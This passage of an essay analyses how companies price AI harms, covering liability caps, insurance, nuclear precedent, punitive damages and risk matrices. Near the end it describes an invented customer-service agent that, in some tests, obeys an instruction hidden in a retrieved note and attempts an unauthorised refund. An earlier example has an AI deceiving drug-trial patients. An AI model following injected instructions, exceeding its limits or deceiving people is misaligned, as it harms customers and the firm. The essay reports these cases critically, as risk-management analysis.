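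Critics of pricing are still troubled by comparisons like the one between these two flaws. By the sums above, the ten wasted minutes, at $167 million, are more than twice as bad as the five deaths, at $68.5 million. The two flaws would be equally bad if the fatal one caused about 12 deaths.

Many people find that conclusion absurd. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks while a very large audience watches a football match. The only way to free him before the match ends is to interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks the station must interrupt it, however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable and small losses to different people don't add up to outweigh a grave loss to one.

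Defenders can answer that nobody knows in advance who the five will be. Each user faces a nuisance worth $3.33 and a risk worth $1.37, and people accept similar risks to save time whenever they drive instead of taking the train. That answer is fairly convincing if the risk is spread evenly and users know about it. It is much weaker if the deaths fall mainly on people with a particular illness while everyone else is only inconvenienced. It is also much weaker if users don't know the medical advice is unreliable, because then they never chose the risk, just as people never chose the arsenic in their water.

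### When a regulator stops using prices

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air. In January 2026 it stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone, starting with a rule on new gas turbines. The EPA (2026) estimates that the rule will save turbine operators between $33.8 million and $87.0 million overall, at a 3% discount rate. It reports the change in emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to both pollutants, only in tons.

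The agency's stated reason resembles one given by critics of exposure figures. The EPA thinks its earlier estimates often gave the public "a false sense of precision", according to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, which rejects the agency's case. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the agency will now consider only the economic costs to industry, and quotes a lung specialist worried about the effect on health. An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering".

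The missing price may not matter much for the turbine rule. The agency's yearly estimates to 2032 add up to somewhere between a cut of about 765 tons of nitrogen oxides and an increase of about 220 tons. The stakes are far larger for cars and power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing their standards would add about $780 billion in damage.

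Heinzerling and Ackerman wanted regulators to protect lives without pricing them, and expected this to lead to stricter rules. The EPA has dropped the prices, but its critics expect the rules to become laxer. Leaving out a price protects people only if the decision-maker gives weight to unpriced harms. An AI company that refused on principle to price its users' health would have the same exposure figure as one that had never thought about it.

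### Whose losses count for more

Prices based on what people will pay also depend on what they can afford. Suppose 10 million of the example firm's users earn $40 an hour and the other 40 million earn $5. One flaw wastes ten minutes of each richer user's time, and another wastes ten minutes of each poorer user's time.

| | Flaw affecting richer users | Flaw affecting poorer users |
|---|---|---|
| Hours lost | 1.7 million | 6.7 million |
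| Harm at each user's own wage | $67 million | $33 million |
| Harm at $20 an hour for everyone | $33 million | $133 million |

When lost time is valued at people's own wages, a flaw that wastes four times as many hours as another counts as half as bad if the people it affects earn an eighth as much. The calculation correctly measures willingness to pay, but poorer people can pay less to avoid the same nuisance.

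The wage studies behind the value of a statistical life have a similar problem. According to Sunstein, critics note that some economists find values more than twice as high for unionised workers as for others, and that white workers are paid far more than African American workers for accepting danger. These gaps probably reflect bargaining power more than how much people want to live. Ackerman and Heinzerling argue in *The $6.1 Million Question* that a better reading of the EPA's wage data would have given at least $9 million to $11 million per life.

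American agencies generally use one value for everybody, much as the last row of the table does for time. This stops an analyst from assigning a lower value to a poor person's death, but readers can't tell from the total who is at risk. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* criticises one-size-fits-all values on that ground, and recommends estimates that reflect the type of risk and the people who face it. But if those estimates are based on willingness to pay, differences in income affect the result again. Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person. In the example, ten minutes counts equally for everyone if dollars are weighted eight times as heavily for the users who earn an eighth as much.

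Sunstein concedes that distribution matters and that it is a problem if risks fall especially hard on the poor. One response is to give losses to poorer users more weight. This also partly addresses the criticism that pricing is too narrow, because a social total that undercounts poorer users leaves out some of the harm. It doesn't address the objection that health and public trust shouldn't be priced at all. It also requires the company to know who its users are and roughly what they earn, which many users would reasonably prefer to keep private.

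## Catastrophes that cost more than the company is worth

Small harms drop out of an exposure figure because nobody claims for them. Very large harms drop out because the company can't pay for them. A company can't lose more than it owns, and limited liability normally protects its shareholders' other property. If a failure has a yearly probability p and would cause harm L, and the company has assets W, then even if courts hold it fully liable:

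private expected loss = p × min(L, W)

The term min(L, W) means the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose the example firm's AI product has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, perhaps by disabling power grids across a continent. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. The firm's equity is worth $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year, or 5% of society's. The firm's expected loss would still be $50 million if the damage were $100 billion or $10 trillion. A 99% value at risk would leave out the disaster.

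The victims might not even receive the $50 billion. Much of a technology company's market value comes from the profit investors expect it to make, and after such a disaster they would expect little. The shareholders would still lose $50 billion, but the victims and the firm's other creditors could share only what the remaining assets sold for.

### The judgment-proof problem

An organisation is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

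In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises spending on care plus expected harm, or x + p(x)L, where x is the spending, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L is the harm the accident would cause. A company that can lose only W minimises x + p(x)W instead. Suppose the example firm can buy a series of safeguards, each of which costs $100 million a year and halves the remaining chance of the trillion-dollar disaster.

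| Safeguard | Yearly chance afterwards | Yearly saving for society | Yearly saving for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05% | $500 million | $25 million |
| Second | 0.025% | $250 million | $12.5 million |
| Third | 0.0125% | $125 million | $6.3 million |
| Fourth | 0.00625% | $62.5 million | $3.1 million |

The first three are worth buying for society, but a firm that considered only its own losses would buy none. It would also have no financial reason to limit damage beyond what it and its insurers could pay. An emergency shut-off that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save society an expected $900 million a year and the firm nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes this point in Noema with the example of an AI system that kills a million people.

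The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If proper care means buying all three safeguards, a firm worth more than $400 billion would buy them to escape liability. Under strict liability, where a firm pays however careful it was, it would buy the third safeguard only if it was worth more than $800 billion. The example firm is worth far less than either amount.

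Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of this effect, but doubts that it is the main distortion in AI developers' decisions. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, and puts more weight on the race for market share. That may be right about founders, but a finance department that ranks safeguards by exposure figure would still value the first one at $25 million.

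### How much companies and insurers could pay

Trout tested whether AI developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion in damages, which is roughly the most that one company can insure commercially. Trout used the finances below, which are mostly from the first half of 2025.

| Developer | Finances | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets in the hundreds of billions each | Yes |
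| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, lost about $5 billion in 2024 | Perhaps, if investors put in more money |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion, yearly revenue of about $2 billion | Perhaps, if investors put in more money |
| Mistral | Valued at about $6 billion, yearly revenue of about $30 million | Probably not |

The two middle rows soon went out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion in one funding round at a valuation of $380 billion, and OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment. Both companies could probably raise $20 billion now, although investors who fund data centres may not want to cover the losses from a disaster. Trout's doubts therefore apply mainly to smaller developers.

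But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Even the four giants' net assets wouldn't cover a $1 trillion loss. Companies with market values in the trillions might raise the money by selling shares, if investors still thought the business was worth more than the claims against it.

Insurers couldn't fill the gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. Larger risks, such as engineered pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure, are almost impossible to insure privately, according to the paper. It projects that AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Trout puts the capital behind all American property and casualty insurance at about $1.1 trillion, so the example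 firm's disaster would use up roughly 90% of the money that also backs home and car insurance.

A court might also count only part of the damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers and a weaker economy. Insurers added to the losses by excluding terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted building projects whose lenders required cover. Courts seldom make a company pay for a general slowdown, so a company would leave such losses out of its exposure figure even if it could afford them.

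### The dismal theorem

A company could ignore the cap on its own losses and report the expected loss to society. It would then have to decide how bad the worst case could be, and that decision might determine the figure it reports.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) examines this problem. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. In a common version, if consumption falls to a fraction C of today's level, an extra dollar is worth C^−η times as much as it is now. With η = 2, it is worth 10,000 times as much when consumption falls to 1% of today's level, and a million times as much at 0.1%.

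Weitzman combines this with uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary. If analysts knew the spread of a bell curve exactly, they could treat extreme disasters as vanishingly rare. When they have to estimate the spread from limited data, they must allow for the chance that it is much larger, which gives the distribution a heavy tail. As disasters get worse, their probability then falls more slowly than the value of an extra dollar rises. According to Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the expected value of an extra dollar in the future therefore has no upper limit, however much data analysts have, unless something limits how bad the worst case can be.

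To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor under consumption, based on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. If that amount is 100 times yearly consumption per person, roughly the value of a statistical life, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%, and a dollar in the worst case counts a hundred times as much as it does with the 1% floor. Nobody knows which amount is right. Weitzman's main point is that a floor makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on where the floor is set.

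William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he argues that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. Since nobody would do that, Nordhaus thinks the loss should be very large but finite. The theorem also doesn't include policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they may not affect the choice among the available options.

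Nordhaus proposes a practical test: include more and more extreme events and see whether the answer stops changing much. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster that costs at least $1 billion, and that the size of the harm follows a Pareto distribution. The table counts any harm above the cut-off as equal to the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Expected yearly harm, tail exponent 0.7 | Expected yearly harm, tail exponent 1.5 |
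|---|---|---|
| $50 billion, the firm's equity | $84 million | $27 million |
| $1 trillion | $241 million | $29 million |
| $100 trillion | $1,031 million | $30 million |

With an exponent of 1.5, the expected loss barely depends on where the analyst cuts off the distribution. With an exponent of 0.7, at the upper end of the estimates for cyber losses, the expected loss is 12 times as large in the last row as in the first. The first row is also the firm's private exposure.

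Nordhaus studied falls in national output since 1950 to see whether real disasters meet the theorem's condition. The estimated tail exponent was 4.2 for all large falls, but only about 2.4 for falls of more than 70% and 2.3 for the 30 largest. Nordhaus concludes that these tails are not heavy enough for the theorem to apply, because an exponent of 3 would require an η of at least 4. That threshold appears to be one too high. If 1/C follows a Pareto distribution, the average of C^−η is infinite once η reaches the tail exponent, so an η of 3 would be enough. For the worst disasters, the threshold would then be about 2.3, which is close to the usual value of 2 and within the margin of error.

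Nordhaus has the stronger argument on whether expected losses are infinite, and Weitzman on how much the estimate depends on where the losses are cut off. Nordhaus accepts that tail events sometimes matter enormously, and lists "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that deserve attention. Anyone who publishes an expected loss for an extreme AI event should state the largest harm included and show how the result changes when that limit is ten times higher.

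### Compulsory insurance

Shavell considers several ways to make judgment-proof companies more careful, including compulsory liability insurance. Few such companies would buy enough voluntarily. Full cover for the example firm's disaster would cost at least $1 billion a year, and 95% of that would pay for harm the firm would otherwise leave to others. If the law required full cover, the firm would have to pay for the whole risk in advance and would launch the product only if it was worth more than the premium.

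Compulsory insurance, like voluntary insurance, would make a firm take more care only if the insurer could check its safeguards and lowered the premium for them. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) finds that where insurers can't do that, requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets may work better. However, this could shut out a small company that can afford to pay for the expected harm of its activity but not for the worst case.

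The largest disasters would cost more than a firm and its insurers could pay. Even if the law made the example firm buy $20 billion of insurance, they could together pay at most $70 billion, or 7% of the damage.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power companies faced the same problem in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act encouraged investment by capping each operator's liability, and it compensates victims through layers of funding, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

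1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If the damage exceeds that, every large reactor in the country contributes equally, up to about $158 million each. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors, which makes about $15 billion.
3. Above that, the operators owe nothing more. Congress has committed itself to reviewing the accident and providing whatever compensation it considers necessary.

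An accident that cost $100 billion would therefore use up the first two layers and leave about $84.5 billion for Congress to deal with. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* presents the third layer as the government's share of an insurance scheme, but victims would receive most of their money only if Congress later voted to pay it.

The second layer affects Shavell's two problems differently. For each reactor, the operator pays only a ninety-fifth of the shared cost of an accident, but it pays for accidents at all 95. If the reactors are equally risky, the expected payment is the same as if the operator paid the whole $15 billion for accidents at that reactor alone, so the cost of running a reactor includes much more of the risk. But an operator that prevents an accident at its own plant saves only its $158 million contribution and the value of the plant. The other operators save the rest of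 the shared cost, so operators have a strong reason to check on one another.

The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, considers the act beneficial to the public at minimal cost to taxpayers. That has been true so far, but no accident has been large enough to draw on the upper layers of coverage. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to about $71 million in payments, well within the first layer.

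*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends exploring a similar structure for AI, in which the government covers the excess losses and can demand security measures or premiums in return. A backstop without a premium is a subsidy, and the paper cites evidence that the free federal backstop for terrorism insurance made companies less careful. An AI scheme would also have far fewer contributors than the nuclear one. If five leading developers promised $5 billion each, they would raise $25 billion, or 2.5% of the cost of the trillion-dollar disaster. Nuclear operators also need a licence and accept regular federal inspections, and these requirements account for much of the industry's accident prevention.

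Developers could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Nuclear operators have one, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits it with an important part in the industry's self-regulation. An AI mutual could pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund alone. It would have few members, though, and they would have to let competitors examine their most valuable systems.

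Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors, who put money in a trust and earn high interest on it. If the specified disaster happens, the money goes towards claims. This cover is expensive because the trust has to hold the full amount from the start, and such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors would also know much less about a model's dangers than its developer does.

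### Strict liability and punitive damages

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the same Noema essay, Weil argues that the law should impose strict liability on frontier AI, as it does on blasting with dynamite. Victims would then not have to prove what a careful developer would have done. But strict liability would not raise the most a developer can pay, and in the example of the three safeguards, firms worth between $400 billion and $800 billion took less care under it than under a negligence rule.

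Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Since courts can't collect damages after such a catastrophe, Weil proposes that they award punitive damages earlier, in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial deceives patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The patients can sue, and the deception suggests that the system could have done something far worse.

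Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm from the uninsurable risk, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and C_T is the expected total of all such damages. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of E_P across all the injuries.

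Suppose N is $10 billion, ordinary damages total $20 million, and one patient's share of them is $2 million. If the patient's injury is as closely tied to the catastrophic risk as the average injury, the patient's punitive award is $1 billion. If it is half as closely tied, the award is $500 million. A developer that prevented injuries without reducing N would still owe the full $10 billion unless it prevented all of them.

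That exception could let a developer avoid paying by eliminating the small, visible failures while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen and relies on the E terms to reduce the problem. Those terms don't help if there are no injuries, and a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concedes that liability works poorly for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

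Juries would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests they use tests of whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. The tests could miss some kinds, so Weil treats the total as a lower bound. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable, and the patient's award is 500 times the ordinary damages.

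Even the punitive damages can exceed what the company is worth. Weil gives the example of a system with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. If each of about 8.2 billion lives is valued at $13.7 million, the American value of a statistical life, then N is about $112 billion. That is more than twice the example firm's equity, so min(L, W) also caps the remedy.

Courts might still do better than the alternatives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that liability is a stopgap until regulators write proper rules. In a talk listed by Harvard College (2026), Weil also proposed insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. These would at least raise the amount a developer could pay.

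Two US Senate bills from 2025 took opposite approaches to developer liability. Senators Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Senator Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish information about how the systems work. The AI LEAD Act would make more harms count towards L and the RISE Act would reduce the number that do, but neither would require developers to hold assets or insurance against a catastrophe.

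### When nobody is left to sue

For human extinction, even p × min(L, W) overstates the developer's expected payment, which is zero whatever the probability, because no court would award damages and nobody could receive them. The same could be true of a lesser disaster that destroyed the courts or the banking system. Extinction would also kill the developer's owners and staff, which gives them a strong personal reason to take care, but a figure for damages and fines doesn't include that reason.

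Trout suggests that governments could charge developers premiums to insure against disasters that private insurers won't cover. Insurance against extinction would be meaningless, but the premium would work as a tax on the risk and could pay for safety research. Setting the tax would be very difficult because no existing test can distinguish a yearly chance of one in a million from one in a billion. On the valuation above, the higher probability would cost the example firm $112 billion a year, 56 times its turnover, while the lower would cost it $112 million.

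Rules that apply before a disaster don't depend on anyone surviving to make a claim. Shavell lists safety regulation and criminal penalties among the remedies for judgment-proof companies, since a regulator can require a safeguard without knowing the company's assets, and managers may fear prison even if the company has no assets left to lose. How well regulation works depends on how well the regulator understands the danger, and it fails if breaking the rules costs less than following them. If the example firm were subject to California's SB 53 and dropped a $100 million safeguard it had promised in its safety framework, it could be fined at most $1 million for that violation.

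## How the choice of figure changes which failures are fixed first

The example firm can't fix every failure at once, and the order depends on which figure its managers sort by. The table shows five possible failures and four such figures. The amounts are illustrative and in millions. The fine ceilings are the most the firm could pay for one breach, and the other columns are yearly averages.

| Failure | Fine ceiling | Expected loss from past records | Private expected loss, catastrophe included | Social expected loss |
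|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of users' data | 80 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Biased hiring tool | 0 now, 60 from December 2027 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Trillion-dollar catastrophe | 1 | No entry | 50 | 1,000 |
| False refund promises | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten wasted minutes per user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 167 |

Fraud against users adds 1 million to the social cost of the data leak, and lost pay for rejected applicants adds 7 million to that of the hiring tool. The catastrophe has a yearly chance of 0.1%, and the firm can lose at most its equity of 50 billion. The refund entry stands for 5,000 promises a year that the chatbot shouldn't have made and that the firm honours, at an average of 100 each. (That money only passes from the firm to its customers, so a strict economist would put the social loss near zero.)

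The ceilings, worked out earlier, assume that the leak breaches the GDPR's basic principles and that the firm doesn't offer its model in Europe, so the catastrophe falls under California's SB 53 and not the AI Act. The hiring tool has two entries because the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for such tools.

A manager who sorts by fine ceiling will start with the data leak and ignore the hiring tool for the next year. One who sorts by past records will also start with the leak, then move on to the hiring tool and the refund promises. The catastrophe isn't in the records because it has never happened.

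Once the ranking includes an estimate for the catastrophe, the catastrophe ranks first, at 25 times the figure for the data leak, even though the estimate counts only 5% of the damage. The cap on the firm's losses makes the figure much smaller, but the catastrophe drops out of the ranking only if the firm limits the list to failures that have already cost it money or that carry a large fine.

The wasted minutes are harder to include because the firm loses nothing from them. However thoroughly it estimates its own losses, this flaw will stay at zero. It counts only in the social column, where it ranks second.

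The catastrophe's rank depends on a probability that nobody can measure. It ranks above the data leak in the private ranking if its yearly chance is above 1 in 25,000, and above the wasted minutes in the social ranking if that chance is above about 1 in 6,000. A manager who preferred to work on the leak could move the catastrophe below it in the private ranking by entering 1 in 50,000, and nobody could prove the entry wrong.

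### Which fixes the firm would pay for

Which failure to fix first depends on the cost of the fix as well as the size of the failure. Suppose the firm can halve each expected loss at the yearly costs below, again in millions. The figure for the catastrophe is the cost of the first safeguard in the earlier example, and the others are invented.

| Fix for | Cost | Saving for the firm | Saving for society |
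|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of users' data | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Biased hiring tool | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Trillion-dollar catastrophe | 100 | 25 | 500 |
| False refund promises | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ten wasted minutes per user | 5 | 0 | 83 |

A firm that considers only its own losses will first fix the refund promises, which saves it 2.50 for every 1 it spends. It will then fix the data leak and stop, having spent 0.7 million in total. For society, all five fixes are worth their cost. Fixing the wasted minutes comes first, saving about 17 for every 1 spent, followed by the catastrophe at 5 and the hiring tool at 4, with the refund promises and the data leak tied for last.

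The cap on the firm's losses therefore does matter at this stage. The catastrophe ranks first by the size of the firm's own loss, but the firm would still not pay 100 million for a fix that saves it 25 million.

Fine ceilings don't help with this calculation, because the maximum fine stays at 80 million even if the chance of a leak is halved. The capital rules that Ames and colleagues criticised had the same fault, since better controls did not lower an American bank's capital requirement.

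### Do figures change what people do?

These differences matter only if people act on the figures. The evidence that they do comes mostly from outside AI.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents came late. The researchers recorded late pick-ups for four weeks. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Late pick-ups at those six centres rose from an average of 8 a week to 16. When the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later, the average rose again, to 19. At the four centres that never had a fine, it fell gradually from 10 to 8.

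Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that parents had been careful at first because they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and it might have been serious. Once the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, less than a babysitter earned in an hour, and they still knew this after the fine was dropped.

A maximum fine of $1 million could have the same effect. If an AI developer's managers had vaguely feared that regulators would shut them down, learning the real penalty might make them less careful. The experiment suggests that this is possible but not that it is likely. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have kept parents on time. In later online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre, people responded to fines by becoming more punctual. Unlike in Haifa, lateness also fell in a French city that fined late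 parents. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The city could also exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think that money was the worst they could face.

Evidence from banks offers a closer parallel to a company's exposure figure. After Germany adopted the Basel II rules in 2007, its largest banks moved their loans, one portfolio at a time, to a system in which the bank's own estimate of a borrower's chance of default determined how much capital it had to hold. For a few years, two banks could be lending to the same firm while only one used its estimate to set capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared such pairs and found that, for the same firm in the same year, the estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29% lower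 than the ones that did not.

The banks charged similar or higher interest rates on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The gap was widest at banks that were short of capital and so had the most to gain. However, estimates for existing loans didn't fall when a bank moved them to the new system, so Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks probably did not simply lower their old numbers. The models seem to have become less accurate once capital requirements depended on them, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to aim for a particular result.

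Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, similarly find that banks with little equity chose less conservative modelling methods. By contrast, AFME's *Uses and abuses of modelling adjustments* found no link between changes to models and the suspected motives, such as being short of capital, but AFME represents banks and has an obvious interest in that result. The German comparison seems more convincing because both banks were estimating the same thing about the same borrower. Still, it concerns loans, which default often enough for researchers to check the estimates, whereas an AI team that was too optimistic about a rare failure might never be found out.

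A manager can also lower an exposure figure without misreporting anything. *Regulatory Arbitrage in the Use of Insurance in the New Standardized Approach* (Migueis, 2020) gives the example of a bank that loses $1 billion in an average year and $15 billion in a one-in-a-hundred year. It buys insurance that covers the first $400 million of losses each year. Since it loses at least that much almost every year, the insurer's payouts mostly return the premium to the bank. But the Basel formula counts losses after insurance and leaves out premiums, so the bank's average loss falls to $600 million. If the bank's multiplier was initially 1, its required capital falls by about 13%, even though its loss after insurance in a one-in-a-hundred year would still be $14.6 billion.

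Migueis describes an incentive but doesn't show that banks have acted on it. The same trick would still work for the example firm. If it insured its refund promises, it could remove 0.5 million from its loss records without changing how likely the other four failures are.

A company can try to reward honest estimates instead. *Forward-looking and Incentive-compatible Operational Risk Capital Framework* (Migueis, 2017) proposes that each bank report the yearly loss it expects to exceed once in twenty years, and hold twice that amount as capital. If its losses exceed the reported amount, it must hold an extra $40 of capital the following year for every dollar of the excess. Reporting $1 too little reduces the bank's capital by $2 every year but adds about $40 one year in twenty, which also averages $2 a year. If the bank reports even less, its losses exceed the reported amount more often, and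 it holds more capital on average. In a simulation that limited how fast the penalty could grow, an honest bank needed $8.3 billion of capital on average, and one that reported its one-in-ten-year loss needed $9.0 billion.

A company could penalize its product teams for inaccurate forecasts of refund costs by cutting their budgets. If a team misjudged the risk of a catastrophe, the penalty would come too late to collect, and the team would know that in advance.

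Exposure figures may also affect which risks people look for. Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, distinguishes primary risks from secondary ones. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argues that professions, insurers and governments had begun to concentrate on secondary risks, with the aim of "avoiding responsibility, blame and financial penalty". He concedes that a firm whose main asset is its reputation has good reason to protect it, but worries about what happens when everyone does so.

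For the example firm, the harm to rejected applicants is a primary risk and a discrimination suit is a secondary one. A manager who worries mainly about the suit may ask lawyers to make the tool easier to defend instead of asking engineers to make it fairer. The insurers who coached employers on avoiding lawsuits seem to have done much the same. But Power's evidence is thin. He started by looking through twenty years of accountancy magazines, and he calls his observations impressionistic.

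There is hardly any direct evidence of how much an AI team's priorities would change if its manager showed it the social column instead of the records. Parents and bankers clearly respond to financial figures, but that doesn't show how strongly AI teams would. Srivastava proposes that companies would avoid more harm by monitoring for the gravest consequences than for the most frequent failures, and lists this as an untested hypothesis. A company could run a simple experiment by giving several teams the same five failures, showing each team a different column, and comparing how they divide an imaginary budget.

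### Coloured matrices

If the example firm stopped using exposure figures, it would probably go back to a risk matrix. Staff rate each failure's likelihood on one axis and its severity on the other, and the colour of the resulting square sets its priority. Matrices are popular even in industries where mistakes kill people. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, covers a review that found 68 papers since 2000 that both used a risk matrix and recommended matrices as best practice.

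In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The results are worst when frequent failures cause small losses and rare ones cause large losses, which Eight to Late (2009), a management blog, describes as quite common. In that situation, a company may do better by choosing at random which failures to fix first.

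Suppose a matrix defines a failure as likely if its yearly chance is above 50%, and as severe if it would cost more than 5 million. Failures that are both likely and severe are red, those that are only one of these are amber, and the rest are green.

| Yearly chance | Cost | Colour | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 million | Amber | 0.9 million |
| 40% | 3.5 million | Green | 1.4 million |
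| 10% | 6.5 million | Amber | 0.65 million |

The green failure has the largest expected loss, but the firm would deal with it last. This order wrongly ranks every other failure above it, while choosing at random would get each of those comparisons right half the time.

Matrices also hide large differences within a square. If the top severity band is "over $100 million", the trillion-dollar catastrophe is in the same square as an equally unlikely lawsuit for $101 million, although its expected harm is nearly 10,000 times as large. Some matrices reduce this problem with bands that widen quickly, as in the UK government's National Risk Register, where each likelihood band covers chances five times as high as the one below. But staff still have to interpret the bands, and Cox points out that two people may give the same risk opposite ratings. One engineer might call the ten wasted minutes trivial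 because each user loses only $3.33, while another calls them severe because the total is $167 million.

Cox's analysis is a strong reason to multiply frequency by severity when a company has reasonable estimates of both, but it is a weaker defence of the exposure figures companies use in practice. Cox judges matrices against the true size of each risk. The example firm doesn't know those sizes, and its past records would be a poor substitute because they leave out the catastrophe, whereas even a crude matrix has a square for rare, disastrous events. A better defence would show that managers make better decisions with exposure figures than with matrices. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, and the evidence for AI exposure figures is no better.

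### Keeping some harms out of the total

A company can keep its exposure figures and record other harms separately. Under Srivastava's R-BED framework, the company sorts consequences into 12 categories, including physical safety, privacy, discrimination, dignity and the environment. It adds up money only for consequences that have a price. For each consequence, it records who would be affected, how badly, how widely and for how long, and whether anyone could undo the harm. It can also prohibit an outcome, so that no profit or saving justifies accepting it. The framework classes insurance as passing a loss to someone else, not as reducing the harm.

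*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. It defines AI risk as one number, the expected magnitude of harm, and divides it among a system's data, hardware and models. Each gets a risk budget, which software can enforce by adjusting the system as it runs. Using one number makes this automatic control much easier, but someone first has to put a death, a leaked password and a wasted minute on the same scale.

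Srivastava illustrates prohibitions with an invented customer-service agent that must never complete a refund without authorisation. In 3 of 20 tests, an instruction hidden in a retrieved note gets the agent to attempt a refund above its limit. The company adds a separate check on its server and has an independent reviewer force 60 such attempts, and none succeeds. With so few tests, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. That is below the 10% limit set in advance for a small trial, so the company can use the agent for 5% of customer requests over 30 days. It is still not allowed to launch the agent fully, because it has no evidence from real use that the prohibited outcome doesn't happen.

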